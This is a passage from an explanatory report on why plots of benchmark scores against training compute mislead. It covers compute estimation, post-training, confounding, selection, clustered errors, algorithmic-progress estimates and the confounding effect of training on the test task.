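The formula fails if errors differ systematically by developer. An analyst may assume 30% utilisation for a company that achieves 50%, or rely on a leaked budget that is too high, which shifts every model from that company in the same direction. Suppose open models at 10^24 FLOP score 40% and closed models at 10^25 score 52%, a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. The slope falls to about 8 if the analyst overestimates the closed models' compute threefold, and rises to about 23 if the analyst underestimates it threefold. Closed developers tend to have both the largest models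 and the least certain estimates, so either error is plausible, and readers cannot tell from the plot which one has occurred.

### Reinforcement learning and the case of GPT-5

Exact pretraining figures would still omit post-training. Epoch AI keeps fine-tuning compute in a separate column, and Ruan and colleagues left instruction-tuning data out of their training-data count, D, because it was typically a small fraction of the total. Leaving it out was reasonable at the time. Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

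Developers then found ways to put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The 6ND rule is of little use here because generating the attempts also takes compute, and developers rarely disclose how many tokens the model generates. The institute cites one estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and a chart that left it out would then show only half the total. The institute did not expect such growth to last much longer than a year.

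The institute also roughly estimates that the newer methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the saving depends on the benchmark. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Adding post-training to the horizontal axis would move the cheaper model right by only 0.04 orders of magnitude and leave the two models almost a full order apart, so a count of operations cannot show why they score the same.

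GPT-5 is the best-known case. Earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that on this trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on coding, search and many other useful tasks. Epoch thinks OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model because it faced competitive pressure and the new methods were not yet ready for a model as large as GPT-4.5. On a cross-model plot, GPT-5 would lie to the left of GPT-4.5 and, for such tasks, above it.

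These figures cover only the final training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, so a plot of final runs understates the compute needed to reach a given score. With experiments included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5.

The institute expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of its compute to check the forecast against. Other closed frontier models of 2026 also seem to lack public estimates. Many estimates were already missing in 2024, when only 20 of the 48 entries in Epoch AI's GPQA table had one.

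### Teachers, synthetic data and thinking time

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, so some of the compute behind the student went into training the teacher. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI remarked that Flash's compute implicitly includes Pro's, but recorded no figure for either. There is no agreed way to count the teacher's compute. A company that already has the teacher needs compute only for the student, while one that starts from nothing needs it for both. If a teacher has ten students, adding its full compute to each student's total would count it ten times.

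Synthetic data, text that a model has written for use in training, raises the same problem. Suppose a teacher model with 405 billion parameters writes the training text for a student with 8 billion. Writing each token takes about 8.1 × 10^11 operations, and training the student on it takes 4.8 × 10^10. The writing therefore uses about 17 times as much compute as the training, but only the training is counted on the axis. Microsoft's phi-1.5, which Ruan and colleagues list among models trained on synthetic data, used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule. It scored 34% on HumanEval, while Llama 2 70B scored 30% with about 700 times the compute. Part of phi-1.5's lead may come from training data that resembles the test.

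Training compute excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, which also raises scores. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and users can often choose how long it works. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the institute's index of overall capability uses each model's highest score across these settings. Two models with equal training compute may therefore have used very different amounts of compute to answer the same benchmark questions.

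Adding the compute used to answer benchmark questions to the horizontal axis would not help, because the amounts are too small. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions uses about 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a ten-millionth of Llama 3 8B's training compute. It is sounder to compare models at the same inference setting, or to draw a separate line for each setting.

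### Expressing post-training gains as compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, for improvements that a count of training operations misses. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and the same kind of model would need an estimated C′ to reach that score without it, the technique's gain is C′ / C. On a chart, the gain is the horizontal distance from the improved model to the curve for unimproved ones. Ruan and colleagues later used a related unit, the compute that a reference family of models would need to match a model's capability.

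Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and many matched an increase of more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, though some techniques needed far more compute to produce each answer. Asking a model to think step by step was equivalent to more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks, but used about ten times as much compute per answer. Picking the best of 100 candidate solutions was equivalent to an increase of more than 26-fold on a mathematics test, but used 200 times as much compute per answer. Training a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations was equivalent to about a tenfold increase.

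Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of their figures also come from comparisons across model families. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 was trained with about twenty times as much compute, so they estimated that the tools were worth more than a twentyfold increase in training compute, but the two models also differed in their training data.

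An analyst cannot correct a plot by moving each model to the right by its compute-equivalent gain, because the gain depends on the benchmark. The post-training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would have. The equivalent increase was more than 130-fold on some other language tests, and on many more there was no gain.

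## Why the slope mixes compute with everything else that differs

The slope of a pooled fit would still be confounded even if the compute figures were exact. An example with six invented models shows how large the distortion can be.

### Two families with the same slope

Suppose an older family, A, and a newer family, B, have three models each.

| Model | Compute (log10 FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
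| A, small | 22 | 30 |
| A, medium | 23 | 40 |
| A, large | 24 | 50 |
| B, small | 23 | 50 |
| B, medium | 24 | 60 |
| B, large | 25 | 70 |

In both families, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. At equal compute, B scores 10 points more than A because its recipe is better. But a least-squares line through all six models has a slope of 12.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an R² of 0.89.

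To see where the extra 2.7 points come from, write each score as

score = a + β × log10(C) + δ × B

where B is 1 for models in family B and 0 for models in family A. Here β, the effect of compute, is 10, and δ, the advantage of B's recipe, is also 10. If the analyst leaves B out of the regression, the slope becomes

pooled slope = β + δ × Cov(log10 C, B) / Var(log10 C)

Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. The fraction measures how quickly the share of family-B models rises along the compute axis. Compute averages 23.5 on the log scale, and the squared deviations from that average sum to 5.5. The products of each model's deviations in compute and in B sum to 1.5. The fraction is therefore 1.5 / 5.5, or 0.27, and the pooled slope is 10 + 10 × 0.27 = 12.7.

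The bias can also make the pooled slope too low. Suppose the developer of B had less money and trained its models at 21, 22 and 23 on the log scale, and they scored 30, 40 and 50. Both families still gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and B's recipe is still 10 points better, but the better recipe is now used with less compute on average. The fraction becomes −0.27 and the pooled slope falls to 7.3.

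If both families had trained at 22, 23 and 24, the fraction would be zero and the pooled slope would be exactly 10. The R² of that fit would be 0.73, so the line with the correct slope would fit less closely than the line with a slope of 12.7.

How much the bias matters depends on what the line is used for. The slope of 12.7 correctly describes the six models in the table. For a fourth B model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the line predicts a score of 82, close to the 80 that B's own trend implies. But if A's developer used its recipe to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, the model would score 60, while the line predicts 69.

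An analyst who knows each model's family can add B to the regression and recover both tens exactly. But real recipes differ in many respects, most of which developers don't publish, so an analyst can't account for the differences by adding a single column.

### Exchangeability

König and colleagues point out that most observational studies simply take a fitted association to be a causal effect on a particular recipe, which they call the recipe-specific treatment effect. This requires an assumption called exchangeability:

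Y(a) ⊥ A for every a

Y(a) is the score a recipe would reach if trained with compute a, and A is the compute it actually received. The symbol ⊥ means that the two are statistically independent, so recipes that received a lot of compute must not be ones that would tend to score higher or lower than the others at the same compute. This condition fails for the six models, because recipe A scores 50 and recipe B scores 60 at 10^24 FLOP, and only recipe B received 10^25 FLOP.

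The assumption would hold if developers set compute at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they instead choose how much to scale after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. He can't tell whether this makes the pooled slope too steep or too flat. It would be too steep if the companies with the largest datasets also have the best methods. But a company with much better methods might lead the market with a modest training run and have no reason to pay for a bigger one, which would make the slope too flat.

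The plotted data cannot show whether exchangeability holds. If ten times the compute added only 6 points, and both developers also gave each larger model better data worth another 4 points, all six scores would be the same as in the table. No calculation on those scores can distinguish this case from the original, even with the family labels. The analyst would need experiments, or knowledge of how the developers made their decisions.

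König and colleagues discuss calendar time more than any other confounder. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given score, but they differ from older ones in training data as well as architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Over the same years, developers shifted their training data towards the kinds of tasks used in benchmarks. Fine-tuning experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this shift accounts for much of the improvement.

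Training compute has grown so steadily that its effect on scores is hard to separate from that of other improvements made over the same years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold per year, or about 0.61 orders of magnitude. Suppose every model lay exactly on that trend, and better recipes added 5 points a year at fixed compute. The pooled slope would then be too steep by 5 / 0.61, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Adding release dates to the regression would not help, because date and compute would be perfectly correlated. Real models scatter around the trend, which gives a regression some independent variation to separate the two, but often not much.

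Adjusting for a confounder requires positivity as well as measurement. Positivity means that every level of compute under study occurs in every group the analyst compares. In the example, A has no model at 10^25 FLOP and B has none at 10^22, so a comparison at either level relies on extending one family's line. In practice, nobody trains a 2020 recipe with a 2026 budget, and the missing comparisons are often the most important ones.

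König and colleagues also list the condition that the treatment of one model must not change the outcome of another. Distillation seems to violate this condition. If a developer gives a teacher model ten times the compute, its students may score higher even though their own training compute stays the same.

### When families respond differently

Even without confounding, the pooled slope may not match the effect of compute for any single developer. Suppose developer A gains 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, developer B gains 14, and both train at the same three levels of compute. There is no confounding, and the pooled slope of 10 is a correct average of the two effects, but it is 4 points too high for A and 4 points too low for B.

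In König and colleagues' notation, a pooled study estimates

τ̄(a, y; Π) = the average of τ(a, y; ψ) over recipes ψ drawn from Π

where Π is the collection of recipes in the sample. The average applies to a particular recipe only if the effect is the same for all of them, or if that recipe happens to be typical. Pooling more families makes the average more precise and can make it less relevant to any one developer. Estimating each family's own slope avoids that problem but needs more models than most families have.

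If an analyst gives each model family its own intercept but fits one common slope, least squares makes that slope an average of the families' slopes, weighted by how widely each family's compute varies. If each family has three models evenly spaced in log compute, one that spans three orders of magnitude gets nine times the weight of one that spans a single order. The average therefore gives more weight to developers that happened to release both very small and very large models, which may be a weighting that nobody would have chosen.

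### Which models reach the plot

Confounding would distort the plot even if it included every model ever trained. Selection is a separate problem that arises because the plot includes only some models. Developers decide which models to release, evaluators decide which to test, and analysts can use only those documented well enough to estimate their training compute.

König and colleagues give the example of developers that privately evaluate many variants of a model and publish only the best score. The published score then depends partly on how many variants the developer had the resources to test. The decision to publish is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Looking only at published models can create a correlation between those two even if neither affects the other.

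The criteria for including models in a database can have the same effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) drew just over half of its models from those that meet Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model. A model can qualify if it had a high training cost, reached state-of-the-art performance, or is highly cited or widely used. An expensive model therefore qualifies whatever its score, while a cheap one has to meet one of the other criteria.

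For example, suppose three models trained with 10^22 FLOP score 20, 30 and 40, and three trained with 10^24 FLOP score 40, 50 and 60. The slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the model that scored 20 is left out, the average of the small models rises from 30 to 35 and the slope drops to 7.5. This can happen even when the two groups' recipes don't differ, so measuring the recipes more carefully would not help. The analyst would need the missing model, or at least a good idea of how models come to be left out.

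Limiting a plot to a narrow range of compute can increase the bias from confounding. Three of the six models in the table used at least 10^24 FLOP. If a chart showed only those three, the slope would rise from 12.7 to 15. The recipe advantage would still be 10 points, but the variance of compute, which is the denominator of the slope, would be smaller.

Epoch AI describes a related problem when comparing benchmarks with each other. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test, so the time horizons correlate strongly with other benchmarks that cover many years. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks may rank models differently over such a short period. A high correlation can therefore result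 from the choice of models as much as from similarity between the tests.

### How many independent models there are

A plot with sixty points may contain far fewer than sixty independent observations. Developers publish intermediate checkpoints and several post-trained versions of one base model, and other groups fine-tune it further. These versions share the base model's pretraining, so they also share most of their compute and many of their strengths and weaknesses.

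Suppose that each of the six invented models appears in ten versions with identical scores. The slope stays at 12.7, but the usual formula treats the sixty points as independent, and the standard error falls from 2.2 to 0.6. The 95% confidence interval narrows from about 6.5–18.9 to 11.6–13.9, which excludes the true value of 10. A rough correction for groups of m models with the same compute is

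effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of points and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two models in a group. With identical versions ρ is 1 and the effective sample is six. With a correlation of 0.9 it is still only 6.6. Base models from one family also share a recipe, so if most of the scatter comes from differences between recipes, the effective sample is closer to the number of families.

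Clustered standard errors let an analyst account for this without specifying ρ. For a slope, the simplest version is

SE² = Σ_g [Σ_(i in g) (x_i − x̄) × e_i]² / [Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²]²

Here x is log compute, e is the vertical distance from the line, and g indexes the groups, which here are model families. The formula adds up the contributions within each family before squaring them. If a family's models all fall on the same side of the line, their errors accumulate instead of counting as separate evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the method to benchmark questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and describes it as a "sliding scale" between counting each group as a single observation and counting every question separately. In its real examples, the adjustment made standard errors up to three times as large.

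*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) explains that the method allows any pattern of dependence within clusters but assumes that the clusters are independent of each other. Model families meet that assumption only roughly, because some come from the same company, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 do, and families from different companies may have learned from the same teacher model. Clustering by developer is safer in this respect but leaves fewer clusters.

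The formula fails when there are very few clusters. When the six models in the table are clustered by family, the contributions within each family add up to exactly zero, so the standard error is also zero. That would imply perfect certainty about a slope that is 2.7 points too steep. Even with many clusters, the formula corrects only the standard error, not the bias in the slope.

Holding out one family at a time is a simpler check, and it tests the slope as well as the forecasts. In the example, dropping either family changes the slope from 12.7 to 10, and the new line misses every model in the dropped family by 10 points. Dropping one model at a time gives an average miss of only about 5 points, because the rest of the model's family stays in the fit. If the slope depends heavily on one family, readers should know which family it is.

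### From a vertical gap to algorithmic progress

Newer models usually lie above a line fitted to older ones, and analysts often convert that gap into a rate of algorithmic progress. In the invented example, B scores 10 points above A at equal compute. Since each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, this is a compute-equivalent gain of ten. The conversion divides the gap by the slope, so any error in the slope affects the result. An analyst who used the pooled line would find B's models only 7.3 points higher than A's relative to the line, divide that by the pooled slope of 12.7, and arrive at a gain of 3.7.

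Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking the slope from within families. They first placed models on a common capability scale, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the slope, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb / k) times less compute. The analysts estimated k within three Llama families, used the average to calculate b for every model with a compute estimate, and measured how fast b rose among the most capable models. It rose by 0.297 a year, which with an average k of 0.168 gives exp(1.77), or about a sixfold reduction in compute each year.

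| Source of the slope | k | Capability gained per tenfold compute | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (first generation) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 20× | 7–50× |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.39 | 6× | 1–50× |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 0.51 | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |

The last row shows the same pattern as the invented example, but in real data. The pooled slope is about 30% steeper than the average slope within families, and the estimated progress is less than half as fast. Ho and colleagues think the pooled slope is biased upwards because the models with more compute also had better algorithms. Its range is narrower because it is fitted to more models, but this does not make it more trustworthy.

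The family-based estimate has weaknesses too. The slope comes from three families of four models each, all from one company, and the high figure from Llama 3.1 puzzled the analysts. The intervals for single families are probably too narrow, because they reflect only the scatter in how b changed over time and not the uncertainty in each family's k. The analysts also excluded distilled models, though developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled. Including the known ones changed the result only slightly, to fivefold a year. A more direct search for newer models that matched older ones with less compute gave estimates from twofold to 400-fold a year.

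Differences between companies can also be mistaken for progress over time. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were a month's progress, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year. The obvious alternative is that the two companies had different training recipes all along. Regressions with separate terms for developers and dates, such as those in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), are meant to separate company differences from progress over time.

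A less extreme version of the dispute concerns an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits lines through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and estimates that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people believe made up for inefficient recipes with a great deal of compute. The commenter expected the method to agree with earlier estimates if those two models were excluded. Later models did match them with far less compute, but this measures how quickly others caught up with inefficient models rather than how quickly the most efficient models improved.

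Whitfill simulated how much such differences could matter. He took the dataset sizes and dates from an earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, and gave developers hidden differences in quality. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when better developers tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5) and at 93% when they tended to use less (−0.5). These figures depend on how large he made the hidden differences, and he warns against taking them too seriously. He also noticed that the 2024 study estimated the exponent for data at about 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. If selection explained the whole discrepancy, the study would have overstated progress about ninefold, but Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of their models. In the Epoch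 AI essay, Ho calls the critique potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

Even a correct b would cover far more than algorithms, because it is whatever capability remains after the analyst subtracts the contribution of measured compute. Better data, post-training, unrecorded compute from teacher models and training on benchmark-like tasks all raise it. Ho now prefers the term "software progress" and thinks that better data may account for most of it. His best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He notes that at this rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their architectures don't look that different.

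The calculation also assumes that the lines for old and new recipes are parallel. Suppose recipe A gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and recipe B gains 15, and both score 30 at 10^22 FLOP. A then needs 3.2 times as much compute to match B's score at 10^23 FLOP, and 32 times as much to match its score at 10^25. If developers moved from small to large models over a few years, an analyst would measure rapid algorithmic progress even though neither recipe had changed.

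Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained small models with old and new designs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested had a combined effect of less than tenfold at small scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. But the improvements made to the Transformer after 2017 left the slope almost unchanged. Nearly all the language models on recent cross-model plots are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain why newer ones lie higher. The differences in k between the Llama families are a more relevant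 reason to doubt that the lines are parallel, but with so few models they may be noise.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual calculation to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of capital and labour. The usual model is

C = A × T

where C now stands for capability, T for training compute and A for the quality of the algorithms. To illustrate how misleading the residual could be, the paper offers an extreme alternative:

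C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only while A is below T. If developers stopped adding compute, capability would stall at T² no matter how many new algorithms they found, whereas under the usual model it would keep rising. The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues conclusively refuted the usual model. Their evidence is weaker than that, because the largest model they trained had about 29 million parameters, and their conclusions about 2023 models depend on extrapolating the fitted lines by roughly five orders of magnitude.

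## Training on the test task, contamination and test conditions

Newer training recipes differ from older ones partly because developers increasingly prepare their models for the kinds of task in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this preparation "training on the test task" and measured how much of newer models' lead comes from it. It differs from contamination, in which the training data contains actual benchmark questions or answers. A model trained on thousands of four-option science questions will probably do better on a four-option science test even if it has never seen any of that test's questions.

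Developers can prepare models for benchmarks openly or indirectly. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into their pretraining text, and Stability AI rewrote part of StableLM 2's pretraining data to resemble question answering. The teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures after extensive trials scored on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method. The researchers scored a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trained a classifier to extend the scores to the rest of the pool and select the best matches. Even the top documents were only moderately similar to the nearest benchmark example (a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 is the maximum), so the method mostly selects related text rather than copies of the questions.

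Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It confounds comparisons on a cross-model plot because it raises scores with almost no extra compute and some developers do it much more than others.

### Fifty-six models before and after the same fine-tuning

The study covers 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, which their developers trained between 2021 and June 2024. The researchers estimated compute with the 6ND rule, tested every model on MMLU and GSM8K in the same way, and fitted this curve:

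A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the accuracy of guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. Models score at chance when log C is below the threshold c_e, and above it accuracy rises linearly with log C, with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. The coefficient θ is therefore the average lead of newer models at equal compute. It corresponds to the recipe advantage δ in the example of families A and B, with two periods in place of two families.

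Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 to separate older models from newer ones because developers' technical reports began to mention instruction data and benchmark-guided data selection around then. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Both gaps were statistically significant with standard errors clustered by model family.

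The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, going through it three times. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 examples from two collections of mathematics problems. The mathematics data total about 600 million tokens over the three passes. That is at most 0.2% of any model's pretraining tokens, so the fine-tuning does not visibly move any point along the compute axis.

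Afterwards, the newer and older models differed by about half a point on each test, with the newer models slightly behind on MMLU. Neither difference was significant. Some older models had risen from chance level by more than ten points, while the newer ones had gained comparatively little. This would be expected if the newer models had already received most of the task training.

In this sample, test preparation mainly changes how high a model lies on the plot, but the newer models' lead also makes a pooled fit that ignores dates slightly too steep. According to the parameter and token counts in the paper's appendix, the newer models received about three times as much compute as the older ones on average. The formula for omitted-variable bias multiplies the newer models' lead by a fraction, which here is between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on how one classifies two models from November 2023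 itself. A straight line through all 56 models would therefore be too steep by a little over 1 point per tenfold increase in compute on MMLU, and by 3 to 4 points on GSM8K.

### Recreating the gap and removing it

If test preparation explains the gap, preparing older models for the tests should produce a similar one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the older models with at least 7 × 10^21 FLOP, the compute of the smallest newer model, and fine-tuned a copy of each for one pass through the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' actual lead. When the researchers fine-tuned both the originals and the copies further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

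They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned versions, its accuracy fell to 52% on both tests, barely better than chance.

As another check, the researchers changed the format of the questions. MMLU prompts list four lettered options, and the model picks one. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the prompt contains only the question and the evaluator calculates which possible answer is the most likely continuation under the model. In that format, newer and older models with equal compute scored about the same on both tests. When the researchers listed the options as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Conversely, scoring MMLU in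 the cloze format cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to a statistically insignificant 0.8.

The format check is the best evidence that contamination is not the main cause. A model that had memorised the answers would presumably benefit in both formats, but the newer models outscored older ones only when the options were listed. The check also does not depend on fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more.

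The result does not depend on the exact date of the split. Moving it to September 2023 or January 2024 gave initial gaps of 6 to 7 points on MMLU and 15 to 16 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning reduced all of them to 1.4 points or less. Comparing models trained mainly on English with models trained on both English and Chinese gave gaps of 9 and 12 points in favour of the bilingual models, and fine-tuning nearly eliminated these too. In a separate test of 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the gaps fell from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

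The correction worked less well on harder benchmarks. The table shows the gap between newer and older base models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Significant afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| ARC-Challenge, options listed | 12.0 | 1.4 | No |
| HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 | 0.9 | No |
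| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

For the last five benchmarks, the researchers reused the models they had fine-tuned for MMLU and GSM8K, so the practice material matched the tests less closely. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. They suspect a similar problem with MATH Level 5, because its questions and answers contain far more mathematical typesetting than the practice data, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the newer models are better at hard mathematics.

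### What equal preparation does to the plot

Fine-tuning shrinks the differences between model families as well as the difference between periods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which probably had very different amounts of test preparation. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked like the best family at every level of compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance, so scaling Pythia appeared to bring no improvement. After fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend. This suggests that practice on the task explains part of the difference in compute efficiency that Ruan and colleagues found between families, and possibly most of it on these two tests.

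Individual models also changed rank. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places.

Fine-tuning also reduced the apparent progress of the field. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew one line for the older models and another for all the models, each tracing the best score achieved at or below each level of compute, and measured the area between them. After fine-tuning, this area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

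Fine-tuning also straightened the curve. Before fine-tuning, the older models scored at chance on MMLU up to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved rapidly, a pattern researchers call emergence. After 64,000 practice examples, this threshold fell to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, and the R² of a straight line through the older models' scores rose from 0.63 to 0.95. On GSM8K, the R² rose from 0.52 to 0.86 after 320,000 examples.

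Part of the increase in R² comes from removing the flat stretch at chance, which no sloping line can fit. Small models with real differences between them can also all score at chance, and practice makes those differences visible. An evaluator who wants to forecast large models from small ones can therefore gain a lot from preparing them all in the same way. However, the models' compute spans nearly four orders of magnitude, which also helps to keep R² high.

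### What the score measures after fine-tuning

One objection to the method is that it changes what the scores measure. A base model's score reflects what it learned in pretraining, while its score after fine-tuning also reflects how well it learns from new examples. Suppose one developer's pretraining data really do teach more mathematics. If the evaluator then fine-tunes every model on 600,000 mathematics examples, the other models may catch up by learning the mathematics, and the scores would be equal even though the original difference in ability was real.

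Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that developers nearly always adapt base models before people use them, and that a base model's score may not predict how good it will be afterwards. Researchers in the 2010s routinely fine-tuned language models on the same task data before comparing them, and stopped only when GPT-3 made it common to put a few examples in the prompt instead. The team also considers it hopeless to detect or forbid test preparation, since developers seldom publish their training data. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it.

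The reply is more convincing for MMLU than for GSM8K. On MMLU the gap also disappeared when the researchers changed only the question format, so the newer models' advantage there came mostly from skill at answering multiple-choice questions. GSM8K questions have no answer options to remove, and the evidence for that benchmark comes entirely from fine-tuning. In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate how much of the newer models' lead remains after accounting for test preparation. The estimate is −0.4 points (standard error 0.9) for MMLU and 0.0 points (standard error 3.2) for GSM8K, so the GSM8K data are compatible with a real advantage of up to about six points.

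These estimates assume that practice saturates, meaning that beyond a certain amount, more of it adds nothing. Otherwise, models that started with more practice would still have an advantage after every model had received the same extra amount. The older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which is some evidence for saturation on those benchmarks. Fine-tuning at the usual learning rate lowered the scores of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers used a lower rate for them. To check that the settings had not favoured the older models, they searched for the best learning rate for each newer model but not for the older ones, and the gap on MMLU changed only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

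Once the models have been equally prepared for the test task, the slope describes how compute affects the scores of models that have specialised in that task. This is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model for one purpose, but less useful to the developer of a general-purpose model.

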